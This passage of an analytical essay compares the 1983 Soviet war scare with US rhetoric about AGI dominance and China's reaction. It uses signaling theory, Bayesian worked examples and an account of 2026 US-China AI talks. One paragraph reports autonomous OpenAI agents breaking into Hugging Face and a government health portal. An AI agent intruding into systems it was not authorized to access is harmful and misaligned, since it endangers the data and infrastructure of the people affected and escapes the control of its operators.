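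This comparison is somewhat unfair to the other explanations. A general can build a bunker against a missile but has no equivalent way to prepare for a speech, so even a speech that frightened him badly might have little effect on military spending. The Warsaw Pact papers that Miles read are a better test because their writers could have discussed Reagan's language as easily as his missiles. The papers mostly cover missiles, budgets and the balance of forces, and some are fairly calm. East German analysts even hoped that "boundless increases" in military spending would leave social programs short of money and bring Western voters over to socialist parties.

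The Foreign Policy Research Institute quotes Benjamin Fischer as saying that the evil empire speech infuriated Kremlin leaders but SDI scared them. This seems to suggest that weapons drove the fear, but in March 1983 SDI was also only a speech. Andropov denounced it within four days, while the commission that ran Soviet weapons programs spent the summer on other business. Andropov's reaction shows that he feared what the Americans might build, even though he had only Reagan's statement that they would try.

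There is less evidence that words changed how Moscow saw the weapons. Former officials recalled that Soviet commanders already believed, without any persuasion from Reagan, that American land-based missiles were first-strike weapons. His language may have affected what they thought he would do with them. Andropov found him unpredictable, and late in Reagan's first year the British ambassador in Washington, Nicholas Henderson, doubted that the Soviets could have "any very clear idea of what the Reaganauts are up to." On this account, the words made an attack harder for Moscow to rule out but did not convince it that Reagan would launch one.

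Andropov was also hostile to people who did not talk like Reagan. Before he became leader, he told Wolf that the West might consider a first strike. According to Miles, he directed his "deepest vituperation" in that conversation at Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, and at Ostpolitik, the West German policy of better relations with the East. Schmidt had also been an early advocate of NATO's response to the SS-20, so it is hard to tell whether Andropov resented his weapons policy or his pursuit of better relations.

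The argument over words and weapons leaves out what American forces did. In 1983 they flew over a Soviet island, probed Soviet borders in operations that even many American intelligence analysts did not know about, and invaded Grenada. After Grenada, Gromyko asked sarcastically whether Washington would now "widen the so-called American way of life to the entire world." Soviet officials had some reason to take these actions more seriously than a speech, because the United States accepted a risk in each of them.

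### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a message cheap talk when the sender spends nothing, risks nothing and gives up nothing by sending it, whether or not it is true. A costly signal requires spending money, running a risk or giving up something needed, so some governments would be unwilling to send it. Casey relied on this distinction in June 1984 when he argued that the Soviet precautions were too expensive to be pure bluster.

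The political scientist Robert Jervis drew a related distinction in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970) between signals, which a government can send whether or not they are true, and indices, which observers trust because they think a government cannot easily fake them. Stalin's intelligence chief was looking for an index when he proposed watching the price of mutton, and most of the items on the KGB's list were meant to be indices too. But observers can misread even an index that is hard to fake, such as a full parking lot at the Pentagon.

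In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis described confirmation bias and several other errors that recur in such cases. People see other governments as more united and deliberate than they are. A government that knows it is peaceful also tends to assume that its rivals know this, so it takes their military preparations as proof of aggression. Reagan came close to describing this last error in a passage of his memoirs that Jones quotes. He wrote that many in his administration had taken for granted that the Russians considered an American first strike unthinkable.

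Ken Booth and Nicholas Wheeler, in *The Security Dilemma* (2008), divide the problem into two decisions. A government must first interpret a rival's preparations without being certain of the rival's motives, and then choose whether to respond with firmness or reassurance. Firmness makes a frightened rival more afraid, while reassurance may invite an aggressor to attack. Miles lists their book among the studies that use Able Archer as evidence. If he is right about the exercise, they lose an example, but their reasoning does not depend on it.

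Suppose a Soviet analyst thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the American government is aggressive, meaning that it would strike first if it believed it could do so safely, and a 95 percent chance that it is defensive. How much a new piece of evidence, such as an American statement, should change his mind depends on how much more likely an aggressive government would be to produce it than a defensive one would be.

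| Evidence | Chance if aggressive | Chance if defensive | Ratio | New estimate, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We have no intention of attacking" | 95% | 95% | 1 | 5% |
| "If attacked, we must prevail" | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 5.9% |
| Orders missiles that can destroy silos | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 7.3% |
| Scraps such missiles under inspection | 10% | 50% | 0.2 | 1% |

To update, the analyst converts his 5 percent into odds of 1 to 19 and multiplies by the ratio. The denial does not change his estimate, because both kinds of government would issue it. The promise to prevail hardly changes it, because most defensive governments would also rather win a war than lose one. Buying the missiles changes it only slightly more, because a defensive government might also want to hit enemy missiles that had not yet been launched. Scrapping them changes it most, because an aggressive government would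 be giving up weapons it needed for its attack.

If the analyst treats the words and the missiles as independent evidence, together they raise his estimate to 8.7 percent. But suppose that hearing officials talk about prevailing makes him doubt the innocent explanation for the missiles, so that he thinks only 30 percent of defensive governments that talk this way would buy them, not 60 percent. The likelihood ratio for the missiles then doubles to 3, and his estimate rises to 16 percent. Words could in this way determine how a rival interprets weapons, even though on their own they moved the estimate by less than a point.

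Hostile words could even be reassuring, because a government planning a surprise attack has good reason to speak softly, as Germany did before June 1941. If 50 percent of aggressive governments and 75 percent of defensive ones would talk openly about prevailing, the remark should lower the estimated chance that the government is aggressive to 3.4 percent. Soviet officers who remembered 1941 might have considered this, but the public record contains little sign that they did.

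The starting estimate also matters a lot. Evidence that raises one analyst's estimate from 5 to 16 percent would raise another's from 40 to 71 percent. Gromyko and Andropov could therefore have read the same newspapers and missile counts in 1983 and disagreed about the danger without either reasoning badly.

### Why a small chance can justify an alert

Even a government that would attack if it could do so safely might be very unlikely to attack in any particular week. Suppose an aggressive government has a 1 in 200 chance of attacking during the week of a large exercise, and a defensive one has no chance of attacking. An analyst who thinks there is a 16 percent chance that the government is aggressive should put the chance of an attack that week at about 1 in 1,250.

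Whether that justifies an alert depends on what the alert costs and how much damage it would prevent. Let the loss from being attacked while unready be 100. If an alert would save some of the bombers and reduce the loss to 95, and costs 0.0025 in fuel, training and tired crews, it is worth ordering whenever

p × 5 > 0.0025,

where p is the chance of an attack. That is true when p is above 1 in 2,000. At the original 5 percent estimate the chance of attack is 1 in 4,000 and the commander does nothing. Missiles and words counted separately bring it to about 1 in 2,300, which is still not quite enough, but at 1 in 1,250 he arms his bombers. The numbers are chosen so that the combination tips the decision. With a cheaper alert, the missiles alone would do it.

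A pre-emptive strike needs far stronger evidence than arming aircraft does. If striking first would start a war that does the Soviet Union 80 units of damage, and waiting would lead to 100 units if an attack comes and none if it does not, striking makes sense only when the chance of attack is above 80 percent. The same commander could reasonably arm his aircraft when that chance is 1 in 1,250 and be horrified by a proposal to use them. This fits Soviet behavior in November 1983 well, though it does not prove that the commanders reasoned this way.

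Alerts are dangerous because the other side can read them as evidence of a planned attack. If the Americans had answered the Soviet alert with their own, and a Soviet analyst had thought this response ten times more likely from an attacker than from a defensive government, his estimate would have risen from 1 in 1,250 to almost 1 in 125. After four such rounds it would have been 89 percent, high enough for a pre-emptive strike. A careful analyst would remember that the Americans might be reacting to the Soviet alert and would give each round much less weight. Jervis's work suggests that people often forget this. Perroots prevented the first round by recommending against an American alert.

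### What Washington learned and when

The first warning came from Britain, which gave the CIA a summary of the KGB's February 1983 instructions after Gordievsky showed them to his British handlers. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, the CIA doubted the warning because it came from a single human source and American satellites and intercepts had shown no sign that the Soviets feared a first strike. Slate's *Apocalypse Averted* (2021) says that top CIA officials remained skeptical for more than a year.

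American officials also knew little about what would alarm Moscow. On November 14, 1983, three days after Able Archer ended, the Pentagon and the CIA completed a joint assessment of the nuclear balance. Jones quotes its admission that "we do not know what would convince them" that an American strike was imminent. The document also conceded that it had implicitly assumed Soviet assessments were similar to American ones.

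Reagan was already thinking about contact with Moscow on November 16, when he wrote in his diary about setting up a channel to the Soviets outside the bureaucracy. Two days later he wrote that they were "so paranoid about being attacked" that Washington should assure them, without going soft, that it had no such plans. The next day a small group of officials discussed the need for a speech, and Matlock began drafting one that month.

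Reagan delivered the "Ivan and Anya" speech on television on January 16, 1984. According to the State Department, it got that name because he appealed to ordinary Soviet citizens. He said that deterrence was essential but "not the beginning and end" of his policy, and he called for a serious dialogue and large cuts in nuclear arsenals. That evening he wrote in his diary that his staff had crafted the speech "to counter Soviet propaganda" that he did not sincerely want peace. In his November entry, he had instead wanted to calm people he thought were frightened, though he could have had both motives.

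The speech did little to calm the Soviet leadership, as the theory of cheap talk would predict. The White House sent the Soviet foreign ministry an advance copy, but the Soviet news agency TASS dismissed the speech as "loquacious rhetoric" with no change of policy behind it. Matlock thought it had more effect on America's allies. Aides to the West German foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, said he danced for joy when he read it. According to an arms-control paper posted by the Nautilus Institute (2012), when Western governments professed interest in arms control, Soviet officials pointed to the missiles being prepared for Europe. The paper's own test of Soviet sincerity was Soviet actions, so each side discounted the other's words in much the same way.

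In May 1984 Hugh Montgomery, who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau, reminded Shultz that the government had reviewed recent Soviet military moves "in response to British concerns." The review produced the 1984 estimate, which found that the Soviets did not really fear imminent war. Reagan was less certain. On June 14 he wrote that although the Soviets were plotting against the United States, "maybe they are scared of us & think we are a threat," and he wanted to meet their leader to find out.

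Casey sent his memorandum on Soviet behavior five days later, so it cannot have prompted that entry. The memorandum was less sympathetic to Moscow than its best-known passage suggests. He introduced his list as evidence of "increasing aggressiveness," although he thought the common theme of the military measures was "not being strategically vulnerable." Shultz's advisers Kelly and Montgomery told him in *CIA Study of Indicators of Increased Soviet Aggressiveness* that they had serious reservations about its tone and method, and called it a "shotgun listing" of reports. The CIA did begin to issue regular strategic warning reports, a more lasting result than the argument over Casey's wording.

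New arms talks opened in Geneva in March 1985, and that November Reagan and Gorbachev met there. They jointly declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought," and that neither side would seek military superiority. Reagan had said the first in April 1982 and much the same as the second when he announced SDI, but neither had reassured Moscow. In 1985 he made the promises jointly with a Soviet leader who had his own reasons to accept them, and breaking them would have embarrassed him more. But SDI continued, and the statement took no missiles out of service. The 1987 treaty removed missiles under inspection, which made it much closer to the last row of the table above.

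### Whether the war scare changed Reagan's mind

The political scientist Beth Fischer (not the CIA historian of the same surname) argues in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) that American policy toward Moscow reversed in about ten weeks. The Hoover Institution's *Reagan's Plan* summarizes her case, then disputes it. On October 31, 1983, Kenneth Dam, the deputy secretary of state, called the Soviet Union the greatest threat to the world's security. On January 16, 1984, Reagan instead called nuclear war the greatest threat and stressed what the two countries had in common.

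Beth Fischer thinks Reagan himself changed his mind after the shooting down of the Korean airliner, a Pentagon briefing on nuclear war, the Soviet alert during Able Archer, and *The Day After*, a television film about the nuclear destruction of a Kansas town. He had seen the film by October 10 and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed." Fischer rejects the explanations that he was courting voters in an election year or that Shultz and McFarlane had taken over policy.

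The Hoover Institution's essay argues that Reagan's January 1984 speech was a change of tactics within a strategy he had held for years. He had been calling the Soviet Union an evil influence since at least 1978, and talking about peace through strength since the mid-1970s. In the speech, he declared that the United States had rebuilt its defenses before he spoke of common interests. The State Department adds that Reagan had approved a four-part agenda for dealing with Moscow, including arms control, in January 1983, ten months before Able Archer. These are good reasons to doubt a complete reversal, but a strategy of toughness first and talks later doesn't specify when to switch, so it cannot explain why Reagan switched that winter.

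McFarlane's testimony has the same gap. In 1988 he said that the speech was a "natural step in a long-planned shift of policy" and that neither Gordievsky's reporting nor the Soviet war scare had caused it. He also said that Reagan had planned to build strength in his first term and return to diplomacy in his second, but Reagan gave the speech a year before his second term began. The election, the war scare and public fear of nuclear weapons are all plausible reasons for his moving early.

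McFarlane later gave the war scare more weight. In a 2009 interview with Jones, he recalled that the Soviet reaction to Able Archer had been on Reagan's mind as he traveled through Asia from November 8 to 14. This recollection is hard to accept in full because Reagan's daily intelligence briefs that week did not mention the reaction. Reagan's remark about Soviet paranoia more likely reflects the British reporting and the many Soviet warnings he had heard that year.

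Other writers are more confident. An article posted by the National Security Archive suggests that the Cold War might not have ended as it did if Able Archer had not made Reagan see the danger of his rhetoric. Law & Liberty's *Getting Reagan Right* rejects the idea that his view of the Soviet Union changed in late 1983 and says the evidence against it is indisputable. That is too strong, because his diary shows him considering that winter and the following June whether the Soviets were really afraid. Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, credits the movement against the arms race. Reagan's statement that nuclear war could not be won supports him, since Reagan made it in April 1982, while the freeze campaign was growing.

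The Foreign Policy Research Institute also misplaces an important event, writing that Reagan learned of RYAN, was shocked, and then invited Dobrynin to a secret meeting at the White House. The meeting took place on February 15, 1983, two days before the KGB sent its London station the instructions that Gordievsky passed on. Reagan already wanted to talk to Moscow before anyone had told him it was looking for signs of an American attack.

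The best-supported view is that the war scare gave Reagan another reason to do something he had already considered, and may have led him to do it sooner. It may have mattered more for the Geneva summit than for the speech. According to an account Jones quotes, Reagan reportedly read Gordievsky's 1985 reports from beginning to end, which he seldom did. The British passed them to Washington that September and October, weeks before Reagan met Gorbachev.

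### What one case with closed archives can prove

Soviet officials feared a surprise attack before Reagan was president, so his speeches were not needed to produce that fear. The MX was not enough by itself to keep Soviet leaders alarmed in 1987. A single case can show in this way that a cause was not necessary or not sufficient, but it is much harder to show how much each cause contributed when several changed together. Between 1981 and 1984 the language became harsher, new missiles approached deployment, American forces operated more aggressively, and three Soviet leaders died or were dying in office.

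Ideally, a historian would compare this period with one in which the United States bought the same weapons but spoke more gently. The nearest substitute is the Soviet specialists' judgment that a second Carter term would have made no difference, but that was their opinion about events that did not happen. Miles points out that there are so few nuclear near misses, real or supposed, that reinterpreting one can change what scholars believe about all of them. He means this as a reason to get the history right, but it is also a reason not to base a general rule about hostile language on this one case.

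The archives could still narrow the question. Between February and April 1983, Reagan gave the evil empire and SDI speeches, and no new American missile arrived in Europe. If a General Staff or KGB estimate of American intentions from February were much less alarming than one from late April, the speeches would be the most likely cause, though the American fleet exercises that began in April would complicate the comparison. Nobody has published such a pair of documents. The public record offers Andropov's statements, which were uncertain in January and accusing by the end of March, and Gromyko's remark to the Politburo in May that he did not think the Americans would dare.

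## Talk of AGI dominance and how China has responded

Soviet analysts in 1983 had to infer American intentions from leaked directives, speeches and magazine articles. Chinese analysts who want to know what Americans would do with AGI have a similar mix of official and private texts. Many of these texts discuss superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, because their writers expect it soon after AGI. A recurring idea in them is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power so large that its holder could dominate all rivals.

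### Who claims that AI could disarm a nuclear power

In a June 2024 essay titled "The Free World Must Prevail," Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the United States to compete fiercely to stay ahead in AI. "Prevail" was the verb that had caused Weinberger so much trouble in 1982. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman 2024) quotes Aschenbrenner's prediction that superintelligence "will give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons." Those who had it, he wrote, would "wield complete dominance" over those who did not.

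Katzke and Futerman point out that no lead could be decisive against a nuclear power unless it weakened that country's ability to retaliate. Anyone who predicts complete dominance over China is therefore also predicting a weaker Chinese nuclear deterrent, even without mentioning missiles. Aschenbrenner seems to have accepted this. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite him among the writers who suggest that AI might find and destroy submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make a leak-proof missile defense possible. Soviet planners worried about similar dangers in the 1980s.

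Aschenbrenner wanted the lead partly for safety. He argued that with a "healthy lead," the United States could spend time making superintelligence safe and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues find it unclear how this would work. As they reconstruct the plan, China would have to refrain from a preventive war while the United States pulled ahead, and Washington would then either intimidate Beijing into accepting its rules or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government. A Chinese reader who followed the argument that far would see coercion in the first outcome and attack in the second. But this is a reconstruction by critics, and Katzke and Futerman describe the usual case for racing as defensive, since its advocates want the United States to get there first so that an adversary does not.

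Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a similar proposal in October 2024. He wanted a coalition of democracies to "use AI to achieve robust military superiority," which he hoped could lead to an "eternal 1991." Katzke and Futerman think statements like this give China and Russia clear reason to worry about their security. The reference to 1991 supports their view, since the Soviet Union ceased to exist that year.

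The claims about submarines and missile defense also appear in texts that warn against a race. Rendall and colleagues trace them to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, and to James Johnson's book on AI and nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and his co-authors feared that officials who could not bear to lose might accept a risk of 10 percent or more of losing control of the technology. All of these works are private opinion, but Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had also chaired a federal commission on AI and national security, so a foreign analyst might not regard his views as entirely private.

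### What the government has said

Official texts are vaguer about what a lead in AI would accomplish. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The sentence does not mention a military use, but the original Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb, as a reader in Beijing would know. The commission's recommendations do not bind the government, and Katzke and Futerman judged a month later that the racing view had not yet significantly influenced military or industrial policy. They thought most people in Washington still wanted a general technological lead over China, which does not require a race to superintelligence.

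The Trump administration officially adopted the language of racing in July 2025, when it published an AI Action Plan titled *Winning the Race*. Rendall and colleagues quote the administration's stated aim of "global AI dominance" and its determination to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers." They cite the plan as an example of the argument that regulation would make the United States lose ground to its competitors. They do not attribute to the plan any claim about submarines, missile defense or a rival's deterrent. Dominance here could mean only having the best companies, but a government that wanted military dominance could use the same word.

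Trump's own statements are just as open to interpretation. In September 2026, while rejecting calls to slow AI development, he declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and said the United States was leading China "and all others," but he did not say what the winner would win. This is an ordinary enough boast to American voters. It contains no plan, but a suspicious reader would find nothing in it to rule one out.

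Company executives have been more explicit about holding China back. In August 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that it was important to take "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals." He was arguing for policies that would benefit his company, and Rendall and colleagues suspect that technology firms have inflated the Chinese threat for such reasons. A Chinese official might still notice that the US government had already acted to slow rivals by restricting chip exports.

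The administration has also made its own language harder to interpret. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence," so his officials now call the whole technology "super intelligence," or SI. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that Xi Jinping had agreed to the new term, though Chinese documents still use "AI." Aschenbrenner used "superintelligence" to mean a war-winning system, but American press releases about trade talks now use the word for any AI. Chinese diplomats doubtless know this, but someone searching American statements for signs of a race to superintelligence will find many more than they would have a year ago.

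### Competition and restraint in the autumn of 2026

| Date in 2026 | Signs of competition | Signs of restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-September | Trump says whoever wins AI wins | |
| By September 21 | | American and Chinese officials hold a first exchange on AI |
| September 25 | | The White House announces an AI dialogue with China and a channel for incidents |
| September 29 | | Trump and six companies sign an accord on self-policing |
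| November 2–3 | | Military officials discuss avoiding miscalculation |
| November 16 | New limits on China's access to chips | |
| November 19 | Trump opposes "globalist" regulation of AI | Trump and Xi discuss human control of AI |
| November 27 | | Planned date of the second exchange |

Rendall and colleagues see the repeated loosening of chip export controls as a sign that the American government has not consistently behaved as if it were racing. For example, it let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to China under certain conditions. This is better evidence than a speech, because a government determined to get a decisive lead would be unlikely to give some of it away.

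It has become weaker evidence since November 16, when the Commerce Department tightened the rules again. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, says the new restrictions cover chips in overseas data centers, where Chinese firms had been renting computing power. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters now need licenses to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though companies based in the United States are exempt. The rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

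China can still buy the H200 under license. Trump has also suggested letting Nvidia sell its newer Blackwell chips there in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced. Selling only older chips to a rival earns money and keeps it behind, so even the looser policy is compatible with a race. The administration is also divided. According to an Associated Press report carried by HeadTopics, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was frustrated with the Commerce Department's delays in restricting some Nvidia chips.

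The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29 is a sign of restraint at home. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement with six technology companies on internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord would reassure someone who feared an American AI accident, but it gives Beijing little information about what Washington would do with a lead in AI.

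### The dialogue with China

The dialogue announced at the end of Xi's September visit to Washington does address China directly. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promised the next exchange "by November 2026." China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" to meet "in November 2026." *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both versions. In both, the countries agree to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

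Officials had held the first exchange a few days earlier, alongside trade talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described it as candid, in-depth and constructive. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese newspaper group UDN, names Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng as the chairs.

The record of the second exchange shows that the two governments planned to meet, but not that they did. On October 8 China's Foreign Ministry would not say when the dialogue would take place and referred the question to other departments, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. UDN later reported that both governments had confirmed November 27. On November 24 an opinion article in the Chinese business outlet Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the meeting as due that month.

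Trump and Xi did discuss AI in person before that date. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use the technology, which "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions." This commitment is the most relevant to anyone who fears an AI-assisted attack, but it is also the hardest to assess. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Xi saying more generally that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control." TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. A promise that nobody can check gives the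 other side little reason to trust it. Even if both governments kept it, a human president could still order a first strike that AI had made possible.

Bessent has described the dialogue as running alongside the competition. In a speech on November 10, he said it was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. After the summit, he also argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation that would stifle AI, according to *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* in the Brazilian magazine Veja.

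The incident channel, something Perroots lacked in November 1983, might do more than the speeches if the governments work out the details. In July a swarm of OpenAI's autonomous agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asked what would happen if such agents entered sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure. He thought it unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway."

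In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution wants news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems to reach both leaders quickly. The China specialist Paul Triolo points out in the same report that both governments would first have to make their own companies report incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Kyle Chan, who is also at Brookings, told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely in the foreseeable future. He also thought Trump's confidence in the American lead made it easier for Trump to approve talks, which would mean that boasting about the lead has accompanied dialogue.

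### Fear of containment

The clearest Chinese complaint is that the United States is trying to hold back China's technology. China's Foreign and Commerce Ministries both objected to the November 16 chip rules, and the Commerce Ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and would take countermeasures if Washington pressed ahead. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, who thinks China needs to stop "this spiral of additional export controls" and reads Xi's unusually warm welcome for Trump as part of that effort. Hers is an outsider's interpretation, but it fits what the ministries said.

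China's purchases may also support it. Bessent told CNBC that Chinese orders for the H200 had been few as China tried to build its own chip industry. If he is right, Chinese buyers are giving up good chips to avoid relying on a supplier that Washington controls, which is stronger evidence than a protest. But Bessent was defending the administration's chip policy, and the buyers may have ordered less for ordinary commercial reasons.

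### Fear of coercion

There is less evidence that China fears American threats backed by superior AI. Each government already uses its control of supplies to put pressure on the other, but this is trade coercion and doesn't require AGI. China, for example, has suspended a ban on exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals that industry needs, and could let the ban return.

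*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary on the dialogue by 玉渊谭天, an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, comes closer. It called for the November meeting to define major risks and settle which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and what happens if it fails to. It also argued that China should take full part in discussions of AI and that more countries should be heard. That suggests an unwillingness to live under rules written by Washington, which is the future Aschenbrenner proposed. But the commentary does not mention him, and any government would want a say in the rules.

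The phrase "strategic stability" is also weak evidence that Beijing thinks American AI threatens its nuclear forces. Trump and Xi agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability," which echoes the language of Cold War arms control. But the Chinese scholars whom Global Times consulted after the summit use the phrase much more broadly. Wu Xinbo connects it with Taiwan and He Weiwen with trade.

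### Fear of attack

These Chinese statements, from Xi's remarks to the broadcaster's commentary, express worry about accidents, loss of human control, and restrictions on Chinese industry. None accuses the United States of seeking AGI in order to strike first, and this record contains no evidence that Chinese leaders fear an AI-enabled surprise attack.

Katzke and Futerman argue that such a fear would be rational. They write that Chinese strategists have a concept of "asymmetric strategic stability" that depends on both countries remaining vulnerable to each other. AI that threatened China's ability to retaliate would end that mutual vulnerability, and China might attack American data centers or chip factories before the project was complete. They call this attack pre-emptive, though it would be preventive in the sense used for 1983, because China would be acting against a future advantage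 rather than an imminent strike. They assume that states are rational and understand what superintelligence could do. They predict what such a Chinese government would conclude, but cite no Chinese official who has reached that conclusion.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that policymakers think this way yet. Superintelligence remains theoretical, and they expect officials without experience of it to dismiss it as science fiction, which would make a preventive war less likely. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on this point. He also argues, in "The Most Dangerous Fiction," that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors." Even if China is not racing, it may still fear a country that says it is, and Rendall and colleagues warn that the American story could persuade China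 to start.

They say only that China does not seem to be racing "at any rate in public." Its public statements may also understate its fears. Soviet leaders stood to gain from public alarm in 1983, but Beijing wants Trump to relax chip controls, and accusing him of planning a nuclear attack would be unlikely to help. If Beijing thought American AI might find its submarines, it would also be reluctant to say so, because that would make its deterrent look weaker.

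The statements that Chinese leaders release after summits are a poor guide to how China reads talk of AGI dominance. Writing by and for the People's Liberation Army would be a better one, because officers might discuss threats to their own missiles more frankly there. The Chinese and US militaries do talk to each other about avoiding miscalculation. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that their working group on crisis communication met in Washington on November 2 and 3 to discuss it. But these are long-running talks about ships, aircraft and crises in general, and the report does not connect them with AI.

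China's military spending does not settle the question either. Katzke and Futerman note that China's recent nuclear buildup has cast doubt on its official policy of never using nuclear weapons first. A government that expected AI to expose its missiles might well build more of them. But China began the buildup before Aschenbrenner published his essay, and ordinary worry about American missiles and missile defenses could explain it. RYAN was much more specific evidence of fear, and at the time the West learned of it only through Gordievsky.

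## Whether the 1983 precedent applies to AGI

Anyone who argues from 1983 that talk of AGI dominance is dangerous relies on five premises:

1. A government hears people in a rival country say that they want dominance.
2. It sees the rival building something that could make dominance possible.
3. It cannot verify the limits of that capability.
4. It assumes the worst about what the rival means to do.
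5. It takes dangerous steps to protect itself.

Superiority talk is the least necessary of these factors. Soviet officials feared a surprise attack before Reagan took office, so a rival's weapons can prompt a government to go on alert even without speeches. If the same is true of AGI, milder language would reduce the danger but not remove it.

The scholars who come closest to making this argument about AGI do not cite 1983. Rendall and colleagues, like Katzke and Futerman, reason from the general security dilemma. Katzke and Futerman's main Cold War evidence is a 1990 joint statement in which Washington and Moscow agreed to favor nuclear forces that could survive a first strike. The political scientist Sarah Kreps also starts from the security dilemma, but her examples are the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. If the comparison with 1983 failed, it would therefore do little damage to their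 arguments.

The comparison can also be useful even if the two cases don't match closely. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It finds that they often use that history for concepts and cautionary examples, which do not require AI to resemble nuclear weapons.

### The talk and the capability behind it

In 1983, it was official policy that the United States must prevail. Reagan had signed the directive, and Weinberger defended the policy in public. Today the most explicit claims about AI dominance come from private citizens such as Aschenbrenner, while official statements leave the purpose of dominance open. A Chinese analyst therefore has less reason to read Aschenbrenner as policy than a Soviet analyst had to read the leaked Defense Guidance that way.

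The capability is also much less definite. In 1983 Soviet officers could see Pershing II missiles arriving in West Germany, but nobody has built a superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman think AI would give a decisive lead only if it both weakened a rival's nuclear deterrent and improved too fast for the rival to keep up. They assume it would do both, to show that even people who believe this should not race.

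SDI is the closer parallel to AGI. Andropov denounced it at once, but Soviet weapons officials paid it little attention that summer. So Soviet leaders could publicly voice alarm about a distant capability without doing much about it.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes conflicting views on how much AGI would change. In it, the political scientist James Fearon doubts that AGI could free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. An attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads almost simultaneously. The plan would have thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could rehearse it. As an illustration, if an attack had 1,000 independent, necessary steps and each worked 99.9 percent of the time, the whole attack would succeed only 37 percent of the time.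 At 99.99 percent per step, it would still fail about 10 percent of the time.

Fearon suggests that the defender could make the attacker's task harder with decoys, routes chosen by coin toss, and missile submarines in inland waters such as Lake Superior or China's Lake Qinghai. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a smuggled warhead. He notes that Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defenses.

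The Soviet response in the 1980s supports Fearon's argument about countermeasures. The Soviet Union had mobile missiles and a backup command system in service before the United States deployed the MX or the Trident D-5, but these countermeasures took years, and Soviet officials were worried in the meantime. Fearon accepts that AGI could make a first strike more likely to succeed against forces as countries deploy them today. He thinks a planned attack would still be unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will fire first.

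Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) write in *Against racing to AGI* that deterrence might weaken if a country merely thought its rival could locate its nuclear forces, because it would have to take more ambiguous signs of attack seriously. Soviet officials in 1983 likewise overestimated the Pershing II's range, or at least planned for a longer one than Washington admitted. Fearon therefore gives much stronger reasons to doubt that a country would gain this capability than to doubt that its rival would fear it. Karl Mueller, in the same collection as Fearon, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe AGI can do.

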